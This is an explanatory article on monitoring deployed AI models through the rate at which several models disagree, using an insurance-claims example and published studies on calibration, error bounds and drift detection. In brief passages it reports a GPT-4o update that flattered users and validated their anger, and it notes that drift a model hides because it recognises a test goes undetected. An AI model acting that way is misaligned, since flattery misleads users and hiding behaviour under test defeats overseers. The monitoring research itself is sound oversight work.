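# Rising disagreement among deployed AI models as an early warning of change

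## What is being proposed, and what would have to be true?

Model monitoring means watching an AI system after its release to see whether it still works as intended. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes monitoring done once the true answers are known from monitoring done earlier, when nobody can yet compute accuracy. One proposal for the earlier stage is to run two or more models on the same requests and track how often their answers differ, which doesn't require the true answers. The hope is that a rise in disagreement would warn of trouble in the incoming data or in one of the models before anyone sees the damage.

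An insurer might use two models to sort the same claims into those to pay at once and those to send to an investigator. It acts only on the first model's answers and runs the second for comparison. For months the models disagree on about 6% of claims, then within a week they disagree on 10%. At 5,000 claims a week, that is a rise from about 300 disagreements to 500. Chance is a poor explanation for the rise because, if the claims are independent of one another, a 6% rate on 5,000 claims has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point.

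The operator wants to know whether the model in charge has started to make more mistakes and whether there is still time to act, but a rise in disagreement alone doesn't establish either. When two models differ on a two-way decision, one of them must be wrong, but the second model could be making all the extra errors. The rise may also be temporary, for example if a storm brought in a batch of unusual claims that will be gone by next month.

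### Why not wait for better evidence?

The obvious check on a model is the label, the known right answer for an input. For an insurance claim, the label is whether the claim turned out to be sound. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay for insurance claims at months to years and calls the interval between a decision and its label the "blind period". Similarly, a bank learns of a default months after it made the loan, and card fraud may surface only through a later chargeback (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Some labels never arrive, as when a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) warns that accuracy measured on the remaining cases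 can be biased, because the model's own decisions determined which cases got a label.

Complaints arrive sooner, but Solozobov says they still come days to weeks after the change, and a rise in complaints may equally reflect a new policy, the season or a staff shortage. Providers of language models have had both problems. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 changed in March 2023, and developers' forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, with no monitoring alert. Three years later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its staff at first had trouble telling these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

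A scheduled test, in which the operator puts the same questions with known answers to the model every week, can reveal a change in the model but not in the claims that customers send, because its inputs are fixed. Tests can also miss changes in the model. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission, after an earlier series of faults, that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in two small open models, a few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer hid most of the drift. It also acknowledges that no such instrument can detect drift that a model hides because it recognises the test.

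Nobody in these accounts measured a disagreement rate. The incidents show a gap in existing monitoring, but they don't show whether tracking disagreement would have filled it.

### The disagreement rate, ensembles and calibration

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the two models and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ the inputs that arrive in a week. The disagreement rate is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{h_1(x_i) \neq h_2(x_i)\},$$

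where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first model's error rate has the same form, with the label $y_i$ in place of the second model's answer:

$$\hat{E}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{h_1(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

The proposal depends on substituting the second model's answer, which is available within seconds, for a label that may take a year to arrive.

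An ensemble is a set of models whose answers to the same inputs are compared or combined. Disagreement among more than two models can be summarized in different ways. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) trains five models to check a commercial product that looks for bleeding in head scans, and records the share of the five that agree with the product on each scan. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares a deployed model with many sampled variants of it and uses the largest disagreement rate found.

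A rival signal, calibrated confidence, needs only one model. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. An operator can then estimate errors without labels, since a thousand claims decided at 90% probability should contain about a hundred mistakes. Prati and de Faria use calibrated probabilities this way in place of labels that are still pending, and the bias of their interim estimate depends on the calibration error. This is a serious weakness because calibration tends to fail when the relation between inputs and right answers changes. The estimate is then usually too favourable, as Solozobov notes, just when the operator most needs it to be accurate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) avoids assuming calibration by correcting model-made labels with a small number of true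 ones.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) argues that a second model can help detect confident errors. When a model is wrong but certain, its own probabilities give no sign of the mistake, but another model may assign the same answer a low probability.

### What can change

A distribution shift is a change in a model's inputs $X$, or in the relation between those inputs and the right answers $Y$. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes but the right answer for any given insurance claim stays the same, as when a hailstorm brings in many claims for damaged roofs. In a prior shift, the mix of right answers $P(Y)$ changes, as when a fraud ring raises the share of bogus claims from 2% to 5% but bogus claims look the same as before. Prati and de Faria stress that a prior shift can change a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy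 on each class stays the same.

Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, if a court rules that standard policies cover flood damage, an insurer should pay flood claims that it was right to refuse before the ruling.

That ruling cannot by itself change how often two frozen models disagree. Apart from sampling noise, the disagreement rate depends only on the two models and the mix of inputs, so if the same sorts of claims keep arriving, it stays at 6% while the error rate climbs. Solozobov rates cross-model disagreement as moderately able to catch concept drift, but his experiment, on about 590,000 card transactions, tested only three other label-free signals. Those signals did not detect concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. The moderate rating can only hold where the inputs also change, or where one of the models changes,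 for instance by learning from recent labels.

A shift in the recorded inputs may also come from a recording fault rather than a change in customers. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity falls in the same way whether people listen less or a failed database join fills the activity counts with zeros. Only a real drop in listening raises cancellations, and it may call for retraining the model, while a failed join calls for a repair to the pipeline. The researchers tested a method that assumes faulty recording when it estimates the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. Its estimate was off by 0.05 when the join had failed, as assumed, but by 0.41 when users' behaviour had changed.

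The model can also change while the data stays the same, most plainly through an update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a new version of GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, although offline evaluations and small user trials had looked good. The company began a full rollback on 28 April. Another case is a serving fault, a failure in the machinery that delivers the answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports a bug that degraded the output for a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025.

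Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of 2026 to three causes, which were a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to be brief. Each affected different traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A disagreement rate averaged over all traffic could also make such changes hard to tell apart.

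Much of this is harmless. A harmful shift is one that raises the model's error rate, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that a warning should catch harmful shifts and ignore benign ones. Its method needs at least some true labels, even if they arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the same problem without any. Harm can also be temporary, as with the hailstorm. The court ruling is a regime change, meaning a lasting change in the process that produces the inputs, the right answers or the model's behaviour, after which past performance is no longer a guide to future performance.

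### Which models to compare, and what it costs

A disagreement rate means little until one knows which two models produced it.

| Comparison | What differs between the models | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies trained with different random seeds | Starting weights, order of the training data | A training run for each copy, then another answer per input |
| Models from different developers | Data, design and training method | No training, but a second full answer per input |
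| Old version against new version | Whatever the update changed | A second full answer per input while both versions run |
| Deployed model against a hidden reference model | Whatever the operator chooses | Anything from one scoring pass to a full answer per input |

Training five copies of a small claims classifier is easy, but almost no one has the resources to do the same with a large language model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for a substitute that needs less computation. They place a probability distribution over the last layer of a single network and draw many alternative answers from it, so monitoring needs only ordinary forward passes, each a single run of an input through the network. Because only the last layer varies, the draws mostly agree, and the researchers have to add randomness to get useful disagreement. Detectron, an older method they compare against, fine-tunes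 models during deployment and needs access to the original training data.

Much of what is needed to compare old and new versions already exists, since large payment processors routinely run a candidate model in parallel before they promote it, according to Solozobov. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests a variant in which the operator fits a lightweight "shadow" model to a recent window of data and compares it with the deployed one. This could detect the court ruling that frozen models miss, but only once there are recent labels to fit the shadow model to.

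The operator has a reference model answer or score live inputs only to compare its output with the deployed model's. Scoring takes much less computation. A language model needs a forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, but Gorbett and Jana score a finished answer by running the reference model over the whole text in a single pass and recording the probability it assigns to each token. They estimate that methods that require the model to generate text take 10 to 100 times as much computation per query. Scoring gives a graded result, so a disagreement rate in the strict sense still requires a cut-off for what counts as disagreement.

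Renting the reference model from another company adds a further risk that the provider will change it without notice. The disagreement rate would then rise with nothing wrong in the claims or the deployed model. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, uses a commercial model as a judge and logs the judge's identity and scores at every run to catch such changes.

A sample of the traffic is enough for the comparison. A random tenth of the insurer's claims, 500 a week, gives a standard error of about one percentage point, which is still small compared with a four-point jump.

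### Three claims that need different evidence

The proposal combines three claims: that disagreement tracks error, that a rise in disagreement marks a harmful change, and that the rise comes before the failure. No published trial appears to have tested all three together on live traffic. One of the closest studies, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), monitored two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts. It used retrospective images and tracked each tool's outputs and agreement with human readers, but did not compare the tools with each other. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that direct evidence on live monitoring of clinical AI is limited in general. Because the evidence is piecemeal, it matters which claim each study supports.

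Labelled data can settle whether disagreement tracks error. One computes the disagreement and error rates on many datasets or periods and checks whether they move together. Under certain conditions, there is a proof that they must. The test involves neither timing nor the cause of the errors. Many shared mistakes would count against the claim, like those on the 138 of 2,919 scans where all five models trained by Fang and colleagues agreed with the commercial product and the product was wrong.

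Showing that a rise in disagreement marks a harmful change requires both episodes in which the deployed model got worse and episodes in which the data changed but the model did not get worse. The detection rate is the share of real problems for which the alarm fires, and the false alarm rate is the share of problem-free periods in which it fires. A study that contains only harmful shifts can measure the detection rate but not the false alarm rate. Disagreement could track error well across datasets and still be a poor sign of harmful change, for example if most rises came from a reference model making mistakes on unfamiliar claims that the deployed model handles correctly.

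Testing the claim that disagreement rises before a change requires dates for both. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows, for a different kind of signal, that a high detection rate does not guarantee early warning. It examines simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and are meant to warn when the model is about to fall into a repetitive loop. On Mistral, one of the models tested, the classifiers had a detection rate of 0.99, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. On two others, Apertus and Llama, they warned ahead of most loops.

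An alarm's lead time, the interval between the alarm and the failure it warns of, also depends on what the insurer counts as failure. If failure is the first wrongly paid claim, disagreement has to rise before the errors do to give any lead time. If failure is the day, months later, when the insurer learns of the losses from the labels, an alarm in the same week as the first errors would still give a long lead time.

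## What does disagreement between models say about their errors?

Part of the answer is pure logic. If every input has one right answer, two models that give different answers cannot both be right, so every disagreement comes with at least one error. Suppose two models differ on 180 of 1,000 inputs. Between them they have made at least 180 errors, or 90 each on average, so their average error rate is at least 9%. If $D$ is the disagreement rate and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two error rates, then

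$$E_1 + E_2 \geq D.$$

Two models that agree on all 1,000 inputs could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so a disagreement rate of zero does not show how often either model is wrong.

For a two-way decision like the insurer's, the relation is exact, because exactly one model is wrong whenever they differ. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If $S$ is the share of inputs that both models get wrong, then

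$$E_1 + E_2 = D + 2S.$$

This is why the insurer can't take a jump in disagreement from 6% to 10% as proof of more mistakes. The jump raises the minimum average error from 3% to 5%, but the true average could have been 7% in both weeks, if both models erred together on 4% of claims in the first week and 2% in the second and made the rest of their mistakes separately. The minimum proves that accuracy fell only if it rises above an average error rate the insurer had already established, such as 4% from an earlier audit.

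The insurer can say more if it knows how good the reference model is, because the same logic gives

$$D - E_2 \leq E_1 \leq D + E_2.$$

If the reference model errs on 2% of claims and the two models disagree on 10%, the deployed model errs on between 8% and 12%. This range depends on the reference model's error rate still being 2% on this week's claims, but whatever made the week unusual may have made the reference model less accurate too.

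None of this works where two different answers can both be acceptable, as often happens with free text.

### Alarms that need no answer key

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to "no-knowledge alarms". The user sets a minimum standard, for example that every model must be right on more than 60% of the inputs in each category. A program then checks whether any answer key would let all the models meet the standard, given their answers. If no key would, at least one model must be below standard, whatever the right answers are.

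The program considers only how many inputs belong to each category, so it doesn't need to try every key item by item. For 25 inputs and three categories, there are 351 possible sets of counts. For each set, the program solves a linear programme, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. The unknowns are how many of a model's answers in each category were right and how many were wrong. Under the constraints, for example, a model can't be right about category A more often than it answered A, or more often than A occurs in the key.

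Corrada-Emmanuel's example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbot answers and choose answer a, answer b or a tie. On 25 comparisons, a panel of the benchmark's creators chose answer a 5 times, answer b 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose answer a 4 times, answer b 18 times and a tie 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that an alarm would fire for any required accuracy above 46%. An earlier version, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), uses the same counts to argue that the two judges cannot both be at least 50% accurate in every category.

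The counts don't support either figure. The answer key could contain 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties. The panel could be right on 5 of the a's, 10 of the b's and all 4 ties, while GPT-4 could be right on 4 of the a's, all 15 b's and 3 of the ties. Both judges would be at least two-thirds accurate in every category, and this key is consistent with the published table of paired grades. No key puts both judges above two-thirds in every category, because such a key could contain at most 5 a's, 14 b's and 4 ties, which is only 23 of the 25 comparisons. The alarm should therefore fire only if the user demands more than about 67% accuracy in every category.

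Alarms based on this logic are less sensitive than the papers suggest. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties, judged against the majority view of human experts. A user who required 60% accuracy in every category would have had good reason for an alarm, but the logic would not have triggered one.

If computed correctly, the alarm has no false positives, because it fires only when at least one model would fail under every possible answer key. This is unusual, but it depends on each input having a right answer. Human experts on MT-Bench agree only about 80% of the time, so an alarm there might mean that some comparisons have no right answer. The alarm also can't identify which model is at fault or detect errors that all the models share.

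The version in the example also uses only each model's totals. Suppose the insurer's two models each send 400 of 5,000 claims to an investigator, with no overlap. They disagree on 800 claims, or 16%, but their totals are identical, so the alarm does not go off. Corrada-Emmanuel describes an extension that uses the paired answers and would take such disagreements into account.

### Two training runs disagree about as often as each one errs

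Two models that each err on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal trained pairs of models of the same design on separate samples of data and found that the models' disagreement rate was close to their error rate. For a two-way decision, this would mean that each model shares about half its errors with the other.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same result when both networks were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed. This is surprising because networks trained so similarly might be expected to make mostly the same mistakes, and so to disagree much less often than they err.

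The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and on SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. When the two networks had separate training data, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate. When they had the same training data, it was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so disagreement tended to underestimate error slightly. For example, networks of one design, trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights, had an average error of 33.7% and an average disagreement of 30.7%.

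Disagreement matched error well even for poor models. With only 2,000 training images, error reached 50% to 60%, and the disagreement and error rates stayed about as close in relative terms. Disagreement generally accounted for more than 85% of the variation in error ($R^2$ above 0.85). $R^2$ fell to around 0.7 when the networks being compared either all used data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or all went without it, so disagreement was worse at ranking similar models.

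These experiments varied the network, for example its width or learning rate, and kept the kind of data the same. When an operator monitors live traffic, however, the models stay fixed while the data may change.

### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. If someone trains the same network many times and 80% of the runs vote for A on an input, the group's confidence in A is 80%. The group is calibrated if A is right on 80% of the inputs where it gets 80% of the votes, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

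For a two-way decision between A and B, the proof starts with all the inputs on which a share $q$ of the runs vote for A.

- *Disagreement.* Pick two runs at random. The chance that they vote for A and B in that order is $q(1-q)$, and the chance of the reverse order is $(1-q)q$. The expected disagreement rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$.
- *Error.* Pick one run at random. By calibration, A is right on a share $q$ of these inputs, and there the run errs with probability $1-q$. On the remaining share $1-q$, B is right and the run errs with probability $q$. The expected error rate is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which is also $2q(1-q)$.

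The two rates are equal at every value of $q$, so they are equal over all inputs. Under calibration, the right answers are distributed like the votes of one more training run, so comparing a run with another run gives the same rate of mismatches as comparing it with the right answers.

Suppose 80% of runs vote to pay one type of claim, and paying is right 80% of the time. The expected disagreement rate is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. The expected error rate is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8$, also 0.32. Now suppose a shift makes paying right only half the time, but the runs vote as before. The expected error rate rises to $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.50$, while the expected disagreement rate stays at 0.32.

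More generally, if A is right on a share $p$ of the inputs, then

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (q-p)(2q-1).$$

The gap is largest when the runs are nearly unanimous. If 95% of them vote to pay and paying is right only half the time, the error rate is again 0.50, but the disagreement rate is less than 0.10.

Jiang and colleagues show that when there are more than two possible answers, a looser form of calibration, averaged over the categories, is enough for disagreement to match error. If that calibration is only approximate, the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a particular measure of calibration error. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this limit was about 4 to 10 percentage points, and the actual gaps were 1 to 3. However, the theorem concerns the average over many runs, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explain why disagreement is usually so close to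 error for a single pair of networks.

### What happens when the data change

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the equality holds under a distribution shift using PACS, a set of images of the same seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained five pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. The figures below are for networks pretrained on a large general collection of images.

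| Trained on | Tested on | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Photographs | Art | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| Cartoons | Cartoons | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Cartoons | Sketches | 26.7% | 24.0% |
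| Art | Art | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Art | Photographs | 5.1% | 5.9% |

Disagreement closely matched error for networks trained on cartoons, but not for those trained on photographs. An operator using disagreement to estimate error would have expected the photograph-trained networks to get 21% of cartoons wrong, but they got 67% wrong.

An alarm only has to detect that something got worse. Jiang and colleagues didn't set out to test one, but their results allow a rough check. Of the 12 changes of style they tried with these pre-trained networks, 11 raised the error rate, and in all 11 the disagreement rate at least tripled. The exception, the move from art to photographs, left the error rate unchanged and didn't raise disagreement.

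This is encouraging, but a larger increase in disagreement did not reliably mean more errors. Among the networks trained on photographs, disagreement was highest on art, where they made by far the fewest errors of the three new styles. Disagreement also failed to rise with errors in one case among networks with no pre-training. When those trained on art were tested on photographs, their error rate rose from 38% to 44% while disagreement fell from 35% to 32%, although these differences are small given the variation between pairs. A switch from photographs to cartoons is also much more abrupt than most changes an insurer would see in its claims.

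Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theorem is least useful when an operator most needs it. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken images from another source. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement between the networks, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Checking whether the networks are still calibrated after a shift requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Using the theorem to estimate error without labels is therefore circular. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

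Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement between training runs equals the group's prediction of its error. In the example with 80% of votes for paying, a randomly chosen vote has an expected confidence of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, which implies an error rate of 0.32. Disagreement between copies of one model therefore measures the group's confidence and isn't an independent check on it. It has the same weakness under shift as a single model's confidence score. This result doesn't cover models trained by different procedures, such as products from different developers.

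In the same experiments, error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, apart from a constant offset, even though calibration was getting worse. Kirsch and Gal conclude that calibration doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern is encouraging for monitoring, because a constant offset would hardly matter for an alarm that responds to changes. However, it comes from adding progressively more disputed inputs within one dataset, not from comparing one week's traffic with the next.

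### Learning the exchange rate between agreement and accuracy

One response to the calibration problem is to look at how agreement changes between old and new data across many models, instead of treating the level of disagreement as an estimate of error. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier finding that plotting many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data often gives points close to a straight line. An operator could use this line to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data, but drawing the line requires labels for the new data.

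Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often falls on nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. In their notation, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the lines straighter. When the pattern holds, the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$ appear in both equations:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{old}}) + b,$$

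$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}) + b.$$

An operator runs several models on old and new inputs, computes how often each pair of models agrees on the old inputs and on the new ones, and fits $a$ and $b$ from the first equation. The operator then uses the second equation to estimate each model's new accuracy from its known old accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239, so a model with 95% accuracy on clear images should have about 88% on foggy ones. Baek and colleagues had the labels, so they could also draw the true accuracy line, which gives about 87%.

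They tested the pattern on more than 20 shifts, with hundreds of networks of many designs. A refined version of the method, which also uses each model's own agreement with the others, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on the eight main datasets where the lines were straight. Assuming that agreement equals accuracy gave average errors of 2.6 to 9 points on the same datasets. Most of the improvement thus came from learning how agreement on the new data relates to agreement on the old data, which doesn't require the models to be calibrated.

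An operator can partly check the method without any labels. On hospital images of tissue (Camelyon17) and pictures from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. The estimates were off by about 5 points on those two datasets, but an operator could see the poor fit in the agreement data and know to distrust them.

The check can't catch every failure. The court ruling on flood damage doesn't change how often frozen models agree, so the agreement points lie almost perfectly along the diagonal. The method would pass its own check and predict no change in accuracy.

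Baek and colleagues report that the two lines match only for neural networks. For random forests and other older kinds of classifier, agreement often formed a straight line too, but with a different slope from accuracy. The method needs at least three models and works better with more, but they don't all have to come from separate training runs. Estimates from copies of one network saved at intervals during training were off by an average of 2.2 points on one shift and 3.6 on another.

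*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the work to large models trained on broad data and then trained a little more for a particular task. Copies of one such model may remain too similar. If they make the same mistakes on new data, they continue to agree, and the method wrongly predicts that they are still accurate.

To make the copies differ, the researchers gave each one a different random starting point for its final layer, a different order of training examples, or a different subset of the examples. Only the different starting points reliably produced matching lines. With those, the estimates on a set of corrupted images were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy, compared with 36% for different subsets and 37% for different orders. Copies trained on different subsets or in different orders can therefore still be too similar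 for their disagreements to be informative.

The method also worked on language tasks when it compared models from different families. With models including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, its predictions of performance on four new sets of reading-comprehension questions differed from the true score by an average of 2% to 6%, compared with 23% to 27% when raw agreement was used as the estimate. However, all these models had received extra training on the task, and none had more than 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The paper reports that the method was unreliable for models without such training, and it leaves long written answers for later study. Comparing two general-purpose language models as their developers supply them therefore falls outside the conditions in which the method worked.

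### A ceiling on error from a model built to disagree

An estimate of a model's accuracy can be right on average and still be far too optimistic in a particular case. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found that existing methods usually overestimated accuracy after a shift, most of all when the model performed worst. They therefore looked for an upper bound on the error rate, which can't be inferred from disagreement by logic alone because disagreement only implies a minimum number of errors.

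Rosenfeld and Garg start from the *disagreement discrepancy* between two models, which is the rate at which the models disagree on the new data minus the rate at which they disagree on the old data. If the second model were always correct, the discrepancy would equal the rise in the first model's error rate. No such model is available, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute, called a critic, to agree with the deployed model on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones.

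The critic represents a bad but plausible case. It gives roughly the same answers as the deployed model on familiar inputs, where that model is known to do well, and contradicts it as often as it can elsewhere. If even this critic can't find much to contradict on the new inputs, the model's error has probably not risen much. The argument rests on one assumption, that the discrepancy between the model and the truth is no larger than the discrepancy between the model and the critic. Under that assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

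$$E_{\text{new}} \leq \hat{E}_{\text{old}} + \hat{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}} + 4n_{\text{new}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}.$$

Here $\hat{E}_{\text{old}}$ is the error rate measured on old data, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the measured discrepancy with the critic, and the last term accounts for random variation in samples of $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ inputs.

Suppose the insurer's model was wrong on 4% of old claims, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of old claims and 15% of new ones. The discrepancy is 12 percentage points, so the model's error rate on the new claims should be at most 16%, before allowing for chance. With 5,000 claims in each sample and $\delta$ set at 1%, allowing for chance adds almost 5 points and raises the limit to about 21%.

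The 15% in this example is the rate of disagreement with the critic, a model trained only to disagree. The operator has to train a new critic for each batch of data it wants to assess. An ordinary monitor would instead record disagreement with the insurer's usual reference model, which was built to sort claims well.

The ceiling is only as trustworthy as the assumption behind it. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the ceiling itself, apart from the allowance for chance, so the theorem isn't independent evidence that the ceiling will hold. They defend the assumption on the grounds that the critic is chosen to make the model look bad, whereas the truth isn't. They also restrict the critic to simple rules that use the model's internal features or output scores, because an unrestricted critic could contradict the model on almost all new inputs, which would make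 the ceiling useless.

They tested the upper bound on 11 image benchmarks. With ordinary training methods, the true error stayed below the bound in 100% of cases when the critic used the network's features and in 99% when it used the output scores. The four rival estimates were at or above the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases, though they were designed as estimates, not upper bounds. The bound differed from the true error by an average of 28 percentage points with the features and 15 with the output scores, compared with 7 to 11 points for the rivals. A bound that loose might help an insurer decide whether to keep a model running, but it could easily miss a rise in error of a few points.

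The bound was predicted to fail with training methods that deliberately make old and new data look alike inside the network. These methods are meant to help a model that does well on the old data do well on the new, but they also remove the differences a critic needs to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree on new ones. With networks trained this way, the version of the bound that used output scores held in only 75% of cases. The bound would also fail after the flood ruling, because the new claims are of the same kinds as the old ones, and no critic can disagree with the model more often on them except by chance.

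The usual method of training a model by gradual adjustments can't directly maximize a count of disagreements, so Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic to maximize a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, even with unlimited data and complete freedom in the choice of critic, the critic that scores best on this substitute may not have the largest disagreement discrepancy. The operator would then underestimate how much a critic could disagree and set the ceiling too low.

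Marchant and colleagues propose a different substitute without this flaw. Training critics with it produced a larger discrepancy than the existing substitutes did in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, and it was especially robust when they deliberately chose difficult new data. It also improved a test for harmful shifts that works on the same principle. Their proof doesn't establish how often the original bound fails in practice, since it concerns unrestricted critics and Rosenfeld and Garg use simple ones. But it does mean that a low ceiling on error may reflect a badly trained critic, and an operator without labels would have trouble telling whether the ceiling is low for that reason or because the model is still working well.

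## Can disagreement tell harmful shifts in data from harmless ones?

When an insurer starts accepting claims through a phone app, more claims may arrive at night, more may include photographs, and the descriptions may get shorter. If the claims model doesn't use any of these features, its error rate stays the same. A monitor that compares this month's claims with last year's will still raise an alarm, because the claims have changed.

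Such a monitor is an input-based detector, which tests for changes in the mix of inputs without using the model. A loss-based detector tracks the model's errors, so the new app wouldn't set it off, but it needs labels. Disagreement-based detectors are meant to be just as selective without labels. Models trained for the same task should give little weight to features that don't matter for it, so a change in those features shouldn't make the models disagree.

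Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, tested this on six public datasets. Halfway through each one, they shuffled values among a quarter of the features for one class of input. Shuffling the most informative features cut a fixed model's accuracy by 9 to 40 percentage points, while shuffling the least informative ones changed it by less than 2 points. The researchers' own detector, MD3, and an input-based detector that compares histograms of every feature both caught all six harmful shifts. Across the six harmless shifts, the histogram detector raised 12 alarms, at least one on each, while MD3 raised none.

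### From spam filters to margin density

The idea behind MD3 goes back at least to 2009. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, Chinavle and colleagues ran an ensemble of spam filters and used changes in the filters' average pairwise agreement to decide when to retrain them. They also periodically tested the filters on labelled emails, in case a change had caused most of them to make the same mistakes, leaving agreement high.

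Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3) counts the inputs that fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty. In the ensemble version, this is the region where the members disagree. Sethi and Kantardzic train 20 decision trees, each on a random half of the features, so they rely on partly different evidence. An input counts as uncertain if the average probabilities for the two classes differ by no more than 0.5. If each tree votes for one class instead of giving probabilities, at least 5 of the 20 must have voted against the majority.

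Let $S_t$ be 1 if input $t$ is uncertain and 0 otherwise. MD3 keeps a running average,

$$M_t = \lambda M_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) S_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is slightly below 1, so old inputs gradually lose influence. The alarm fires when $M_t$ differs from its usual level by more than two standard deviations, both estimated from the training data. In the experiments, a separate classifier made the actual predictions and the trees only monitored the data, a separation that the later Predict-Detect framework turned into a defence against attackers.

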